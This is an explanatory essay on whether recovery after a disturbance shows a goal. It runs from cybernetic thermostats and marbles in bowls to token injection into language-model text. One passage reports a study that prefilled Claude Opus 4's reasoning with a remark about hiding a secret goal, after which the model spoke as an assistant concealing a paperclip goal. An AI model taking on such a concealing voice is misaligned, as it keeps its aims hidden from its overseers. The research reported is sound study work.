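# Recovery after disturbance as evidence of goals, from thermostats to language model characters

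## What does it mean to test for a goal by disturbing a system?

A disturbance test checks whether a system has a goal by pushing it away from what it was doing and seeing whether it comes back. The idea is older than language models, but researchers now apply it to them by inserting foreign words into a text while the model is still producing it, then checking whether the earlier pattern or speaker returns. How much such a return proves is disputed.

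When someone opens a window in a room that a thermostat holds at 20 degrees, the air cools to 17, the sensor registers the drop, and the heating comes on. Some time after the window closes, the room is at 20 again. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to where it started. It rolls back, overshoots a few times and comes to rest at the bottom.

Many people would say that the heating has a goal of 20 degrees because it returns to that temperature after a disturbance. In 1943 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, based a definition of purpose on this kind of error-correcting behaviour. But the marble recovers just as reliably, and hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Its return is fully explained by gravity pulling it down the slope and friction slowing it. So either the marble has a goal in some very minimal sense, or people who credit the heating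 with one are relying on something besides its recovery.

### States, pushes and basins

The following terms come from the study of dynamical systems, which are things whose condition changes over time by some rule. The *state* of the marble is its position and velocity. Velocity matters because a marble moving fast through the bottom of the bowl won't stay there. A *perturbation* is a change made to the running system from outside, here the push of the finger. *Recovery* is the system's return, after a perturbation, to the state or pattern it was in or heading for.

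The marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl is in a *stable equilibrium*, a resting state that a system returns to after a small displacement. This is the simplest kind of *attractor*, a state or cycle that a system moves towards from nearby states. The pendulum of a wound clock has a cycle as its attractor, because it returns to its usual swing after a light knock. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to it. The marble's basin extends roughly to the rim of the bowl, and a push that carries the marble over the rim sends it across the table, where it does not come back. A system that fails to recover once may therefore still have had an attractor, because the push may have been too large.

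Some physical systems don't recover from disturbance, so the test can rule things out. Alex Flint gives two examples in the 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*. If you move one ball on a billiard table while the others are still rolling, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint treats recovery as the defining feature of what he calls an optimizing system, and he accepts that a ball in a valley therefore counts as one.

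He also describes a case inside a computer, which is closer to what experimenters do with language models. A short program finds the square root of two. It stores a guess x, starting at 1, and repeatedly shifts x a small step in whichever direction lowers (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the next step starts from the new number, and the program can still reach 1.414. It does not recover from every number, although Flint counts every number the computer can represent as a starting point that works. A guess overwritten with −1 ends up at −1.414, where (x² − 2)² is also zero. With the step size in his code, 0.001, a guess overwritten with 30 overshoots by a growing distance and never settles. Whether the program recovers therefore depends on the number the experimenter types in, and a language model's recovery may likewise depend on which sentence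 is used to disturb it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called weights. The model takes text as input and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

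At each step the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(y) is the score of token y, its probability is

p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a setting that governs how often the model picks tokens other than the most probable one. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 3 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token comes up about 88 percent of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 98 percent, and at T = 2 it is 73 percent. As T approaches zero the top token wins every time.

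The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network for the next step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the procedure in two expressions:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T), sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁).

Here sₙ is the text after n tokens and yₙ₊₁ is the next token. The first expression represents drawing that token, and the second represents appending it to the text. The weights stay the same while the text changes at each step, so the text so far is the main record of where the process stands. Later steps also use intermediate values computed at earlier tokens, but the network normally derives those from the text as well.

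A text therefore differs from a marble in two ways. Farid points out that the process never returns to an earlier state, because the state is the whole text and the text only grows. Claims about attractors in generated text are about its recent stretch, where a pattern can come back. The second difference matters more for the disturbance test. A marble that has rolled back carries no trace of the push, whereas an inserted sentence stays in the text, and the network processes it again at every later step.

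How far the vocabulary of dynamics carries over to language models is partly an empirical question. Farid grades each borrowed concept as proved, measured or conjectured. He counts repetition loops, in which a model keeps repeating a phrase, as measured cycles. He marks the corresponding idea of a basin, that some prompts lead into loops and others do not, as a conjecture.

### Whose goal it would be

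Most text has a speaker, such as a narrator, a politician giving an address or a helpful assistant. That speaker is the *character*, which is distinct from the network that computes the scores. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, calls the network together with its sampling procedure the *simulator*, and the characters it generates *simulacra*. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals to the extent that the role-play is convincing. Shanahan and colleagues think the simulator has no agency.

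*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a story to illustrate the distinction between a character's goals and those of the network that writes the character. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The network continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. It makes sense to ask what David wants, but it does not follow that the network wants the job.

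One set of weights can also produce speakers who contradict each other. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave role-play prompts to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and asked whether it was a large language model. One reply was that it was both a large language model and an engineer. The answer was a flat no when the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from the region associated with its default assistant character.

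The LessWrong forum post *role playing vs self modelling* disputes so clean a split by comparing the default assistant with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model that plays Kennedy keeps encountering things that don't fit the role, such as coding problems and a Python interpreter. A model that plays an AI assistant encounters users and tools, which do fit, so the assistant is a more accurate model of the thing that produces the text. This argument has some force for assistants but very little for a sea captain in a story, so the captain is a better first example.

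### The captain's return

Suppose a model is writing about a cargo ship in a storm. The captain has spoken only in short, rough orders for two pages. The experimenter stops the model just after an opening quotation mark, types "I would so love to hear how everybody feels about our route," and lets the model continue. In the next lines, the captain curses the helmsman and orders the wheel hard over.

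This is *token injection*, which means inserting or replacing tokens in a model's output during generation and letting the model continue. In Farid's notation, the experimenter has supplied a few values of y by hand. The rest of the procedure runs as before, and no label distinguishes the planted sentence from the captain's other lines.

An odd sentence can still stand out because it is improbable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a reply by the Assistant, the default character of Anthropic's Claude models, and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say it. Models of this kind are fairly good at spotting such lines and turning away from them, which the researchers attribute to training that makes them resist such tactics. The same experiment shows that the text is the main record but not the only one. When the researchers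 also planted a representation of the word in the network's internal activity before the point where the word appeared, the model said it had meant to say the word. Planting the representation after that point did not make it apologise for the word less often.

Characters do not always recover after a disturbance. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished remark about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the remark by naming the goal as making paperclips, then continued in the voice of an assistant with something to conceal. They think it very unlikely that training had rewarded any such goal, and suspect that the network drew on stories about dangerous AI. Here the inserted words served as information about who was speaking. Characters can also change without being disturbed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites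 earlier work in which a Llama model talking to itself drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

Even a recovery that looks complete needs further testing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent, set up to be "Paul", that began to treat Paul as a third party and denied that it could talk to the user over the chat service Discord. When the user contradicted it, it went back to speaking as Paul, apparently as normal. The researchers then tested separately whether the model was enacting the persona again or only sounded like it.

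When behavior recovers after a disturbance, the model's default may have returned rather than the character. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed characters from books and scripts in simulated story worlds and compared each choice a character made with the choice the same model made without the persona. On three choices in four, the model's default already fell within what the persona would accept. So if the captain's next act after the planted sentence is sensible, it may owe little to his persona. His curses are better evidence that the captain has returned, since the model is less likely to produce them by default.

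If the captain did recover, one explanation is that he has a goal. Marks and colleagues roughly define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaving so as to bring about the preferred states. A captain with agency in this sense wants his ship afloat and his crew obedient. The planted sentence has put both at risk, and his next lines repair the damage. On this explanation, the network's computation includes the aim of the captain it is modelling, and it produces those lines because they serve that aim. The network itself need not want anything. This is not far-fetched. Marks and colleagues argue that a network could not have written David's lukewarm reference without modelling what David intended, though they leave open whether all the agency in an AI assistant belongs to the character.

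The rival explanation doesn't require a goal. The input still contains two pages of rough orders and only one sentence that doesn't match them. In the stories the network learned from, a man who has barked orders for two pages usually goes on barking them, so the network gives rough phrases high scores. The sampler picks them, and each one makes further rough phrases more likely. On this account, the earlier text brings the character back to rough speech as the slope of the bowl brings the marble back to the bottom.

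*As X, Do Y* (2026) shows how heavily a character can depend on the text that sets it up. It paired eight personas with three tasks and looked for signs of the persona in short continuations. With the persona's description in the prompt, 16 of 24 continuations contained at least one sign, compared with 1 of 24 when the description was deleted. Removing the persona's contribution from the network's internal state at one layer, at the last position of the prompt, had little effect (15 of 24), because the network keeps attending to the description as it generates text.

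That fits the second explanation well, but it does not rule out the first. A captain who steers toward an aim would also disappear if someone deleted every line that made him a captain. Under both explanations, each token appears because its score was high enough for the sampler to pick it. They differ in whether that score depends on an aim that the lines serve or only on the way the captain has talked so far. The finished page, with the captain shouting again, looks the same in either case.

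## Why did the founders of cybernetics define purpose as error-correcting feedback?

A *teleological* explanation accounts for something by the end it leads to, as in "the cat ran across the yard to catch a mouse." Taken literally, this seems to make the catch a cause of the run, although the run came first. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) said that teleology had a low standing in science because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. They regretted that scientists, in rejecting such causes, had also stopped taking purpose seriously.

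Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. Suppose a torpedo steers towards the noise of a ship's engine. At each moment, the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the noise sets the rudder. That angle exists before the rudder moves, so the explosion at the end of the run doesn't have to cause the steering. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that this kind of error controls, where the error is the gap between an object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". They left the general question of causality aside. A machine can obey strict deterministic laws and still be teleological in their sense.

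The idea came out of war work. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device never worked very well, as Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, but the project drew their attention to feedback. Engineers had used feedback since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to apply the same analysis to animals and people. He credits this partly to Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and a friend of Wiener's.

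### Looking from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study an object through its inputs and outputs, deliberately leaving out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They called this the behavioristic method. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object.

This restriction let them describe machines and living things in the same terms, even though the two are very different inside. They compared the human eye, which has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, with a television receiver, which handles an image one point at a time as if it had a single cone. But machines and living things can behave alike when seen from outside, as when a torpedo and a cat each close in on a moving target.

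The restriction also makes disturbance a natural test, because an observer who can't look inside an object can still change its input and watch its output.

However, the authors looked beyond external behaviour, basing the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action. They argued that when someone decides to drink from a glass of water, the person selects a purpose, and the right muscles contract without separate commands. They thought this explained why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary movement by stimulating the motor regions of the brain. In their view, the stimulation activated the pathways to the muscles but did not set off a purpose. This claim about internal organisation fits poorly with a method that ignores it.

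### How they classified behaviour

The founders counted any externally detectable change in an object as behaviour, so they needed to narrow the term, and they began with energy. In *active* behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy in its output, though it may have stored that energy earlier. In *passive* behaviour, all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. They also counted a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it.

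This division rules out the marble in the bowl before any question of purpose comes up, because the finger that pushed the marble up the side supplied the energy for its roll back down. The heating remains a candidate because the energy that warms the room comes from the fuel it burns, not from the cold air at the window. But energy is a crude guide to purpose. By this standard, a hawk that soars while it looks for prey is passive, and a computer running on mains electricity is active whatever its program does. The energy test therefore can't distinguish one kind of language model output from another.

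They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Their examples are machines:

- A roulette wheel is purposeless because its makers designed it to be.
- A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its own movement has no final condition to reach.
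- A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works, since someone can also fire it at random.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers call such machines servomechanisms.

A wound pendulum clock recovers from a light knock, and its behaviour is active because it draws on stored energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues nevertheless classed clocks as purposeless. They did not discuss knocking a clock, but their verdict implies that an active system can recover from a disturbance and still lack a purpose.

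The authors also saw that the words "may be interpreted" were a weak point. They conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. This vagueness matters because an observer could treat some final condition as the goal of almost anything, including the clock, which eventually runs down and stops. Feedback gave them a more precise test.

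### Feedback that corrects and feedback that adds

Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns to it as input. When the returning part has the same sign as the original signal, as it can in an electrical amplifier, the feedback is *positive*, and it adds to the signal without correcting it. In the narrower sense, the machine's error relative to a goal controls its behaviour, and signals from the goal hold back output that would otherwise go beyond it. This is *negative feedback*, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word only in this sense.

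The founders of cybernetics had good reason to leave positive feedback out of their definition of purpose. Positive feedback can keep a process going, but it amplifies whatever is already happening and has no goal state to measure against. Repetition loops in language models are an example of positive feedback, because each repeat of a phrase makes the next more probable.

Their position on whether purpose requires feedback is less clear. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they divide purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without it. These statements are consistent only if the class depends on when the feedback occurs. A snake needs some signal from a frog before it strikes, but the strike is so fast that signals about the frog's movements probably can't travel from the snake's eye through its nervous system to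 its muscles before the strike is over. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses. The founders class the strike as purposeful but not teleological. They compare it to a machine that can be set to hit a luminous object even though it isn't sensitive to light.

So on their account, an act can have a purpose without showing any recovery. The biologist Ernst Mayr later went further and denied that feedback was essential to goal-directedness. As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Mayr accepted that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite perturbations, but he thought that an evolved program, such as a genetic one, starts the process and feedback only makes it more precise. Because the program exists before the process starts, Mayr's account also avoids a cause that comes after its effect.

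The last division in the 1943 paper separates feedback with prediction from feedback without it. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The paper calls the cat's prediction first-order because it involves one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target also has to foresee the stone's path, which makes the prediction second-order, and the paper ranks shooting with a bow or a sling higher still. An observer has to move the target to see these differences.

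### How much a feedback loop corrects

The paper contains no formula, but the simplest one in control engineering shows what negative feedback does to a disturbance. Let x be the error, here the number of degrees by which a room falls short of 20. Let d be the disturbance, measured as the shortfall that cold weather would cause if the heating stayed off. The heating opposes the error in proportion to its size, so its contribution is −Gx. The number G is the *gain*, which in this example is how many degrees of warming the heating supplies for each degree of shortfall. The remaining error is

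x = d − Gx.

Adding Gx to both sides gives (1 + G)x = d, and therefore

x = d/(1 + G).

Suppose the cold alone would lower the room by 10 degrees and the gain is 9. The error is then 10/(1 + 9), or 1 degree, and the room settles at 19. That 1-degree error produces 9 degrees of warming, which offsets all but 1 of the 10 degrees lost to the cold. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.1 degrees, while a gain of 0, meaning no heating, would leave it at 10.

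In this design some error remains while the cold lasts, because that error keeps the heating on. When the weather turns mild, d and x both fall to zero and the room returns to 20. An observer sees the room recover, and also sees a response that grows with the disturbance and acts against it. Recovery therefore came to look like the visible mark of purpose, since a system that corrects errors gives little sign of doing so until something causes one.

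The same arithmetic shows how recovery can mislead. If a room cools by only 1 degree on a winter night, it may have a thermostat with a gain of 9, or walls so thick that it would have cooled by only 1 degree without heating. To tell these apart, the observer has to measure d, for instance by switching off the heating and seeing how far the temperature drops. If it drops by 10 degrees, the heating had been preventing 9 degrees of cooling. But the observer has to know which part to switch off, and may not be able to learn that from inputs and outputs alone.

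If someone wires the heating backwards, so that it cools a cold room further, the sign of the correction changes. The equation becomes x = d + Gx, so x = d/(1 − G). A gain of 0.5 now doubles the shortfall from 10 degrees to 20. With a gain of 1 or more, the shortfall keeps growing until the equipment reaches its limits.

Negative feedback can also fail when it acts too strongly or too late. Suppose that the correctly wired system, with its gain of 9, can cool as well as heat, but reads the temperature once an hour and applies the whole correction in the next hour. In theory, the room is 10 degrees too cold in the first hour, 80 too hot in the second and 730 too cold in the third. Engineers use the term *damping* for moderating the response, for example so that the room moves only a twentieth of the way each hour towards the temperature that the full correction would produce. The room's shortfall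 then goes from 10 degrees to 5.5, then to 3.25, and approaches 1.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that steers towards a moving light. The machine overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side, turns back too far and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They found this strikingly similar to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. Such a patient shows no obvious motor disturbance at rest, but when the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

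The patient clearly has a purpose but fails to achieve it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses undamped feedback to raise a general difficulty for theories of goal-directedness based on patterns of behaviour. If a machine always overshoots its target, its behaviour may include no successful recovery to distinguish it from a machine that has no goal.

### Persistence under varied disturbance

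Over the next ten years, several writers looked for evidence of a goal in how a system copes with many different disturbances. Hunting illustrates why. If a pheasant always flew past along the same line, a gun clamped in one position could hit it. Conant and Ashby describe a more realistic hunt, in which the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's stance, the wind and the light all vary. A hunter who still hits the bird must be adjusting the shot to the circumstances.

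Conant and Ashby identify these sources of disturbance with what Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote on the theory of biology in 1950, called the *coenetic variable*, a common cause that affects both the situation and the response. When a hunter shoots at a bird, for example, the bird's angle of approach determines where the shot must go and, because the hunter sees the bird, where the hunter points the gun. Sommerhoff called the resulting match *directive correlation* and, as Tugby notes, defined it by what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. One successful shot can't establish directive correlation, because it doesn't show that the hunter would have aimed lower and still hit the bird if it had come in lower.

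Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher of science, gave a related account in 1953. The two central terms in this tradition are *plasticity* and *persistence*. In Tugby's summary, a system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, to stay on course. A falcon shows plasticity when it reaches prey from different parts of a field, and persistence when it changes course because the prey has moved.

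Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it, so a push from outside is not enough. The soft sentence inserted into the ship captain's speech counts as a disturbance only if he would have kept speaking softly without some compensating change. If the sentence's effect would have worn off on its own, his return to shouting is no more a sign of persistence than the warmth of the thick-walled house.

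Braithwaite's account also has difficulty with goals that are never reached. Tugby reports that a critic called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because observers can attribute a goal only after they have seen systems of that kind reach it. The machine in the 1943 paper that steers towards a light and always misses would then have no goal, even though its designer built it to hit the light.

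*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gave the most detailed treatment of recovery. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, demonstrated stability with a thermostatically controlled bath that returned to its usual temperature after being chilled or overheated. He required predictable limits on the temperature rather than an exact return. If a bath set to 37 degrees starts at 40, an observer might be able to predict that it will stay between 36 and 40. If one component of the thermostat is fitted backwards, the observer can't give such limits without using facts such as the melting point of the solder. Ashby added that an experimenter can't judge a thermostat's stability while something keeps interfering with it, a condition that applies to any disturbance test.

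He also described a test in which the experimenter changes the state to which a system returns, instead of only disturbing the system, and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. He printed a tracing of a bath's temperature as someone changed the control setting. The temperature followed each new setting "as if it were a goal". A radar-controlled searchlight similarly follows an aircraft that swerves.

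Ashby thought that an automatic anti-aircraft gun, correcting its aim from the radar reflections of the aircraft and of its own shell-bursts, would behave indistinguishably from a gun with a human operator, but he did not conclude that it had a mind. On his account, every stable system meets different displacements with matching reactions, and he gave the pendulum as proof that this takes neither life nor intelligence. When someone pushes a pendulum to one side, a force develops that moves it back the other way. Ashby was willing to call this goal-seeking too, provided that the word carried no metaphysical implications. Under the 1943 classification, the pendulum's swing back is merely passive, because the push supplies its energy, but the philosopher Richard Taylor still used a pendulum to argue against the definition in 1950.

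## Why does a ball in a bowl count against that definition, and can the definition be repaired?

Returning to a state after a disturbance is not enough to make that state a goal, because many things without goals do this, including Taylor's pendulum. If it were enough, the pendulum would have the goal of hanging straight down, and a marble would have the goal of lying at the bottom of its bowl. Sugar water would have a goal too. Glucose dissolved in water takes two main forms, which turn into each other until about 36 percent of the sugar is in one form and 64 percent in the other. If a chemist stirs in more of either form, the mixture drifts back to the same ratio.

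Anyone who resists this argument must either insist that the marble has a goal or find a further condition that thermostats meet and marbles don't. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the search for that condition the equilibrium problem and argues that nothing in a system's dynamics will solve it.

The 1943 definition by Rosenblueth and colleagues requires an error signal to control the behaviour, which seems to exclude the marble because no signal passes to it from the bottom of the bowl. But they also wanted to classify objects by their inputs and outputs alone, and from outside, an error signal and a slope can look exactly alike.

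### One curve from a marble and a heater

Fill the bowl with syrup so thick that the marble creeps back to the bottom without overshooting. Let x be the marble's distance from the bottom. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, the slope pulls the marble back with a force of about wx/R, where w is the marble's weight in the syrup. The syrup resists with a force proportional to the marble's speed, c·dx/dt. In very thick syrup the two forces balance almost at once, so c·dx/dt = −(w/R)x. Dividing by c gives

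dx/dt = −kx, with k = w/(cR).

Now let x be the number of degrees by which a room falls short of 20. Someone has chilled the room on a day when it is 20 degrees outside. A proportional heater supplies heat at the rate Hx, and warmth leaks in through the walls at the rate Lx. If C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, then C·dx/dt = −(H + L)x, and therefore

dx/dt = −kx, with k = (H + L)/C.

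Both equations have the solution x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt). Suppose that k is 0.1 per minute in each case, and that the marble starts 3 centimetres from the bottom and the room starts 3 degrees too cold. The gap, in centimetres or degrees, is 1.1 after ten minutes, 0.4 after twenty and 0.15 after thirty, so the two graphs differ only in their units.

The room would also recover with its heater off, but more slowly, because k would then be L/C. The ratio H/L is the gain G from the earlier thermostat formula. With a gain of 9, the heater makes the room recover ten times as fast, so an unheated house of the same size that leaks ten times as much heat would recover at exactly the same rate.

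The two systems also respond in the same way to a lasting push. If a steady draught chills the room, or a steady current in the syrup drags the marble sideways, each equation gains a constant term b. Both systems then settle at x = b/k and stay there until the draught or the current stops. An observer who records only x, however carefully, can't distinguish a system that corrects errors from one that rolls downhill.

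The vocabulary also obscures the difference. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006), a teaching page for science students, uses a ball in a bowl to illustrate stable equilibrium, which it links to negative feedback loops.

### The clock

A marble at rest and a room at 20 degrees are both steady states. The pendulum clock is a harder case because it returns to a motion after a disturbance. Engineers call it a *self-sustained oscillator*, meaning it uses a steady source of energy to maintain its own rhythm. Its weight or spring supplies the energy, and a toothed mechanism called the escapement releases it in small pushes.

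Suppose friction takes a tenth of the pendulum's energy on each swing and the escapement adds one unit. The pendulum settles at 10 units, where friction removes exactly what the escapement adds. If a knock leaves only 6 units, the next swing has 0.9 × 6 + 1 = 6.4, and the one after that has 6.76. The shortfall goes from 4 to 3.6 to 3.24. If the knock raises the energy to 14 units, the excess shrinks by the same steps. Averaged over many swings, the difference from 10 units again follows dx/dt = −kx.

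The clock doesn't recover fully from every knock. A very hard knock can leave the pendulum with too little swing to work the escapement, and the clock stops. If a knock makes the clock a second late, it stays a second late, because the mechanism has no record of when the next tick was due.

The clock needs friction to return to its cycle after a knock. Bedau's own example of a cyclic equilibrium is a frictionless pendulum, which would keep its new swing after a knock, as a satellite keeps its new orbit. *The ground of optimization* makes the same mistake, because it uses the satellite as an example of a system that doesn't recover and later as an example of a cycle that attracts. Because the clock does return to its cycle, it is also the closest mechanical analogue of a language model's repetition loop.

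### Taylor's compass needle

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected to much more than the definition's handling of cases like the marble. For instance, he noted that under the cyberneticians' definition of behaviour, a motionless object shows behaviour whenever the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their original paper.

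Taylor took negative feedback to mean that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. The marble qualifies on that reading, because moving up the side brings it onto a steeper slope, which pushes it back harder. Taylor also brought up a compass needle, which swings back to north after someone turns it aside.

According to von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the needle's motion as passive but thought it desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. The 1943 paper had divided only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, so it had no place for a passive object with a purpose. If the needle has a goal, it is hard to see why the marble doesn't. Two of the three founders had therefore accepted the objection's supposedly absurd conclusion, although they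 could still deny that either object was teleological in their narrower sense.

Von Glasersfeld thinks Taylor misunderstood feedback. In a feedback device, the same effect doesn't always lead to the same next action, because the action depends on how the incoming signal compares with an internal reference. A room at 18 degrees turns the heating on if the dial is at 20 and leaves it off if the dial is at 16. He finds the compass a misleading example because he thinks the outside magnetic field wholly determines where the needle rests, as the wind does for a weathervane. But the needle's own magnetisation also matters, since a needle magnetised at an angle to its length would settle with its tip pointing north-east in the same field. The direction of magnetisation works rather like a dial setting, though changing it takes a strong magnet.

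*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the cyberneticians' reply: a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or mechanical sensors and controls steer the car. This is a good argument for treating people and machines alike, but it doesn't address the problem of the marble. For that, they would have needed a car with no driver or sensors, rolling down a gully that ends where the man is standing. If someone shoved the car sideways, the gully would bring it back on course.

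### Counting only active behaviour

An obvious repair is to count recovery only when the behaviour is active in the 1943 sense, meaning the system supplies its own energy. This excludes the marble but still counts the heater.

The repaired definition also includes the pendulum clock. If a knock slows the pendulum, the falling weight supplies the missing energy, and the swing returns to its usual size. Ten units of energy per swing is as definite a condition as a thermostat's 20 degrees, and the clock returns to it just as reliably, although Rosenblueth and colleagues would say that the clock has no final condition to reach.

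The energy test also gives odd results when the disturbance is in the opposite direction. If a knock makes the pendulum swing too widely, friction brings it back to its usual swing without energy from the weight. If the room is too warm, at 23 degrees on a cold day, a heater that can't cool switches off and heat escapes through the walls. In both cases, the return uses none of the system's own energy. Read strictly, the test would attribute a goal to the heating when the room is too cold but not when it is too warm.

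### Nagel's independence condition

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, began with plasticity and persistence as marks of goal-directed behavior. Bedau restates these marks in terms of deflecting forces, which move a system away from a state, and restoring forces, which bring it back. His example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90 percent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

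A ball in a bowl is plastic, because it can reach the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns after any push that doesn't carry it over the rim. Nagel saw this problem, and Bedau quotes him as saying that without a further condition the label would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous. Bedau adds that the definition would assign the wrong goal to a broken regulator. For example, a heating system that holds the room at 14 degrees because of a faulty sensor is plastic and persistent with respect to 14 degrees.

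Nagel's further condition, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure, requires a system's variables to be independent. At any given moment, the value of one must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. This is meant to exclude systems such as a pendulum. If someone pulls the bob 10 degrees to one side, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force equal to 17 percent of its weight, and at 20 degrees with 34 percent. The disturbance fixes the compensation by a law of nature, so an ordinary pendulum at 10 degrees can't have a different pull. By contrast, a room at 17 degrees is compatible with a burner that is off, half open or fully open, because only the wiring makes the burner respond to the temperature.

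Bedau considers five answers to the question of which variables must be independent, and rejects them all. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes the length of the band and can't be derived from gravity. If the condition requires two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets it, but a house with a single heater and no other source of warmth does not. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. If the deflecting forces must be independent of the restoring forces, almost every working regulator fails, because a regulator works by matching its restoring forces to the deflecting ones.

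Nagel later allowed for that last point. His revised condition requires the variables to be independent apart from any link that the system itself creates. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The machine itself creates the link between speed and spread, so the engine with its governor counts as goal-directed.

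Bedau replies that if the bowl's sides were broken away, the marble's distance from the centre would no longer determine any force pulling it back. The bowl creates the link between distance and force, so the marble passes too.

The problem is the choice of variables. The marble's distance from the bottom and the force on it seem to be tied together by law. But its distance and the curvature of the bowl are independent, because a marble can lie 3 centimetres from the bottom of a steep bowl or a shallow one. The restoring force, wx/R, depends on both, so the law and the bowl together fix the force, just as the laws of physics and the wiring together fix what the burner does at 17 degrees. Nagel's condition gives the intended answer only if the bowl counts as part of the law and the wiring as part of the system, and the condition provides no reason to divide them that way.

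A defender of Nagel could strengthen the definition by requiring a part that changes in response to the disturbance and then brings about the return. The burner is such a part, since it has a state of its own and can keep burning for a minute after the room has reached 20 degrees. This requirement excludes a rigid bowl, which keeps the same shape wherever the marble goes. But it doesn't exclude a soft rubber bowl, whose wall dents under the marble, then springs back and helps push it down.

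Bedau makes a similar point against the idea that marbles and pendulums lack goals just because they are too simple. He imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hung from a balloon above an electromagnet and coupled to a second pendulum. He then puts it all in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and lets the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge set the temperature of the rubber. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the system is still only a pendulum.

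### Powers and the controlled variable

William Powers, who brought control theory into psychology, focused on what a system does to oppose a disturbance. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) describes a general control loop. An input device turns some quantity in the environment into a signal, and a comparator subtracts that signal from a *reference signal*, which represents the level the system seeks. The difference drives an output device, which has its own energy source. The environment carries the effects of the output back to the input.

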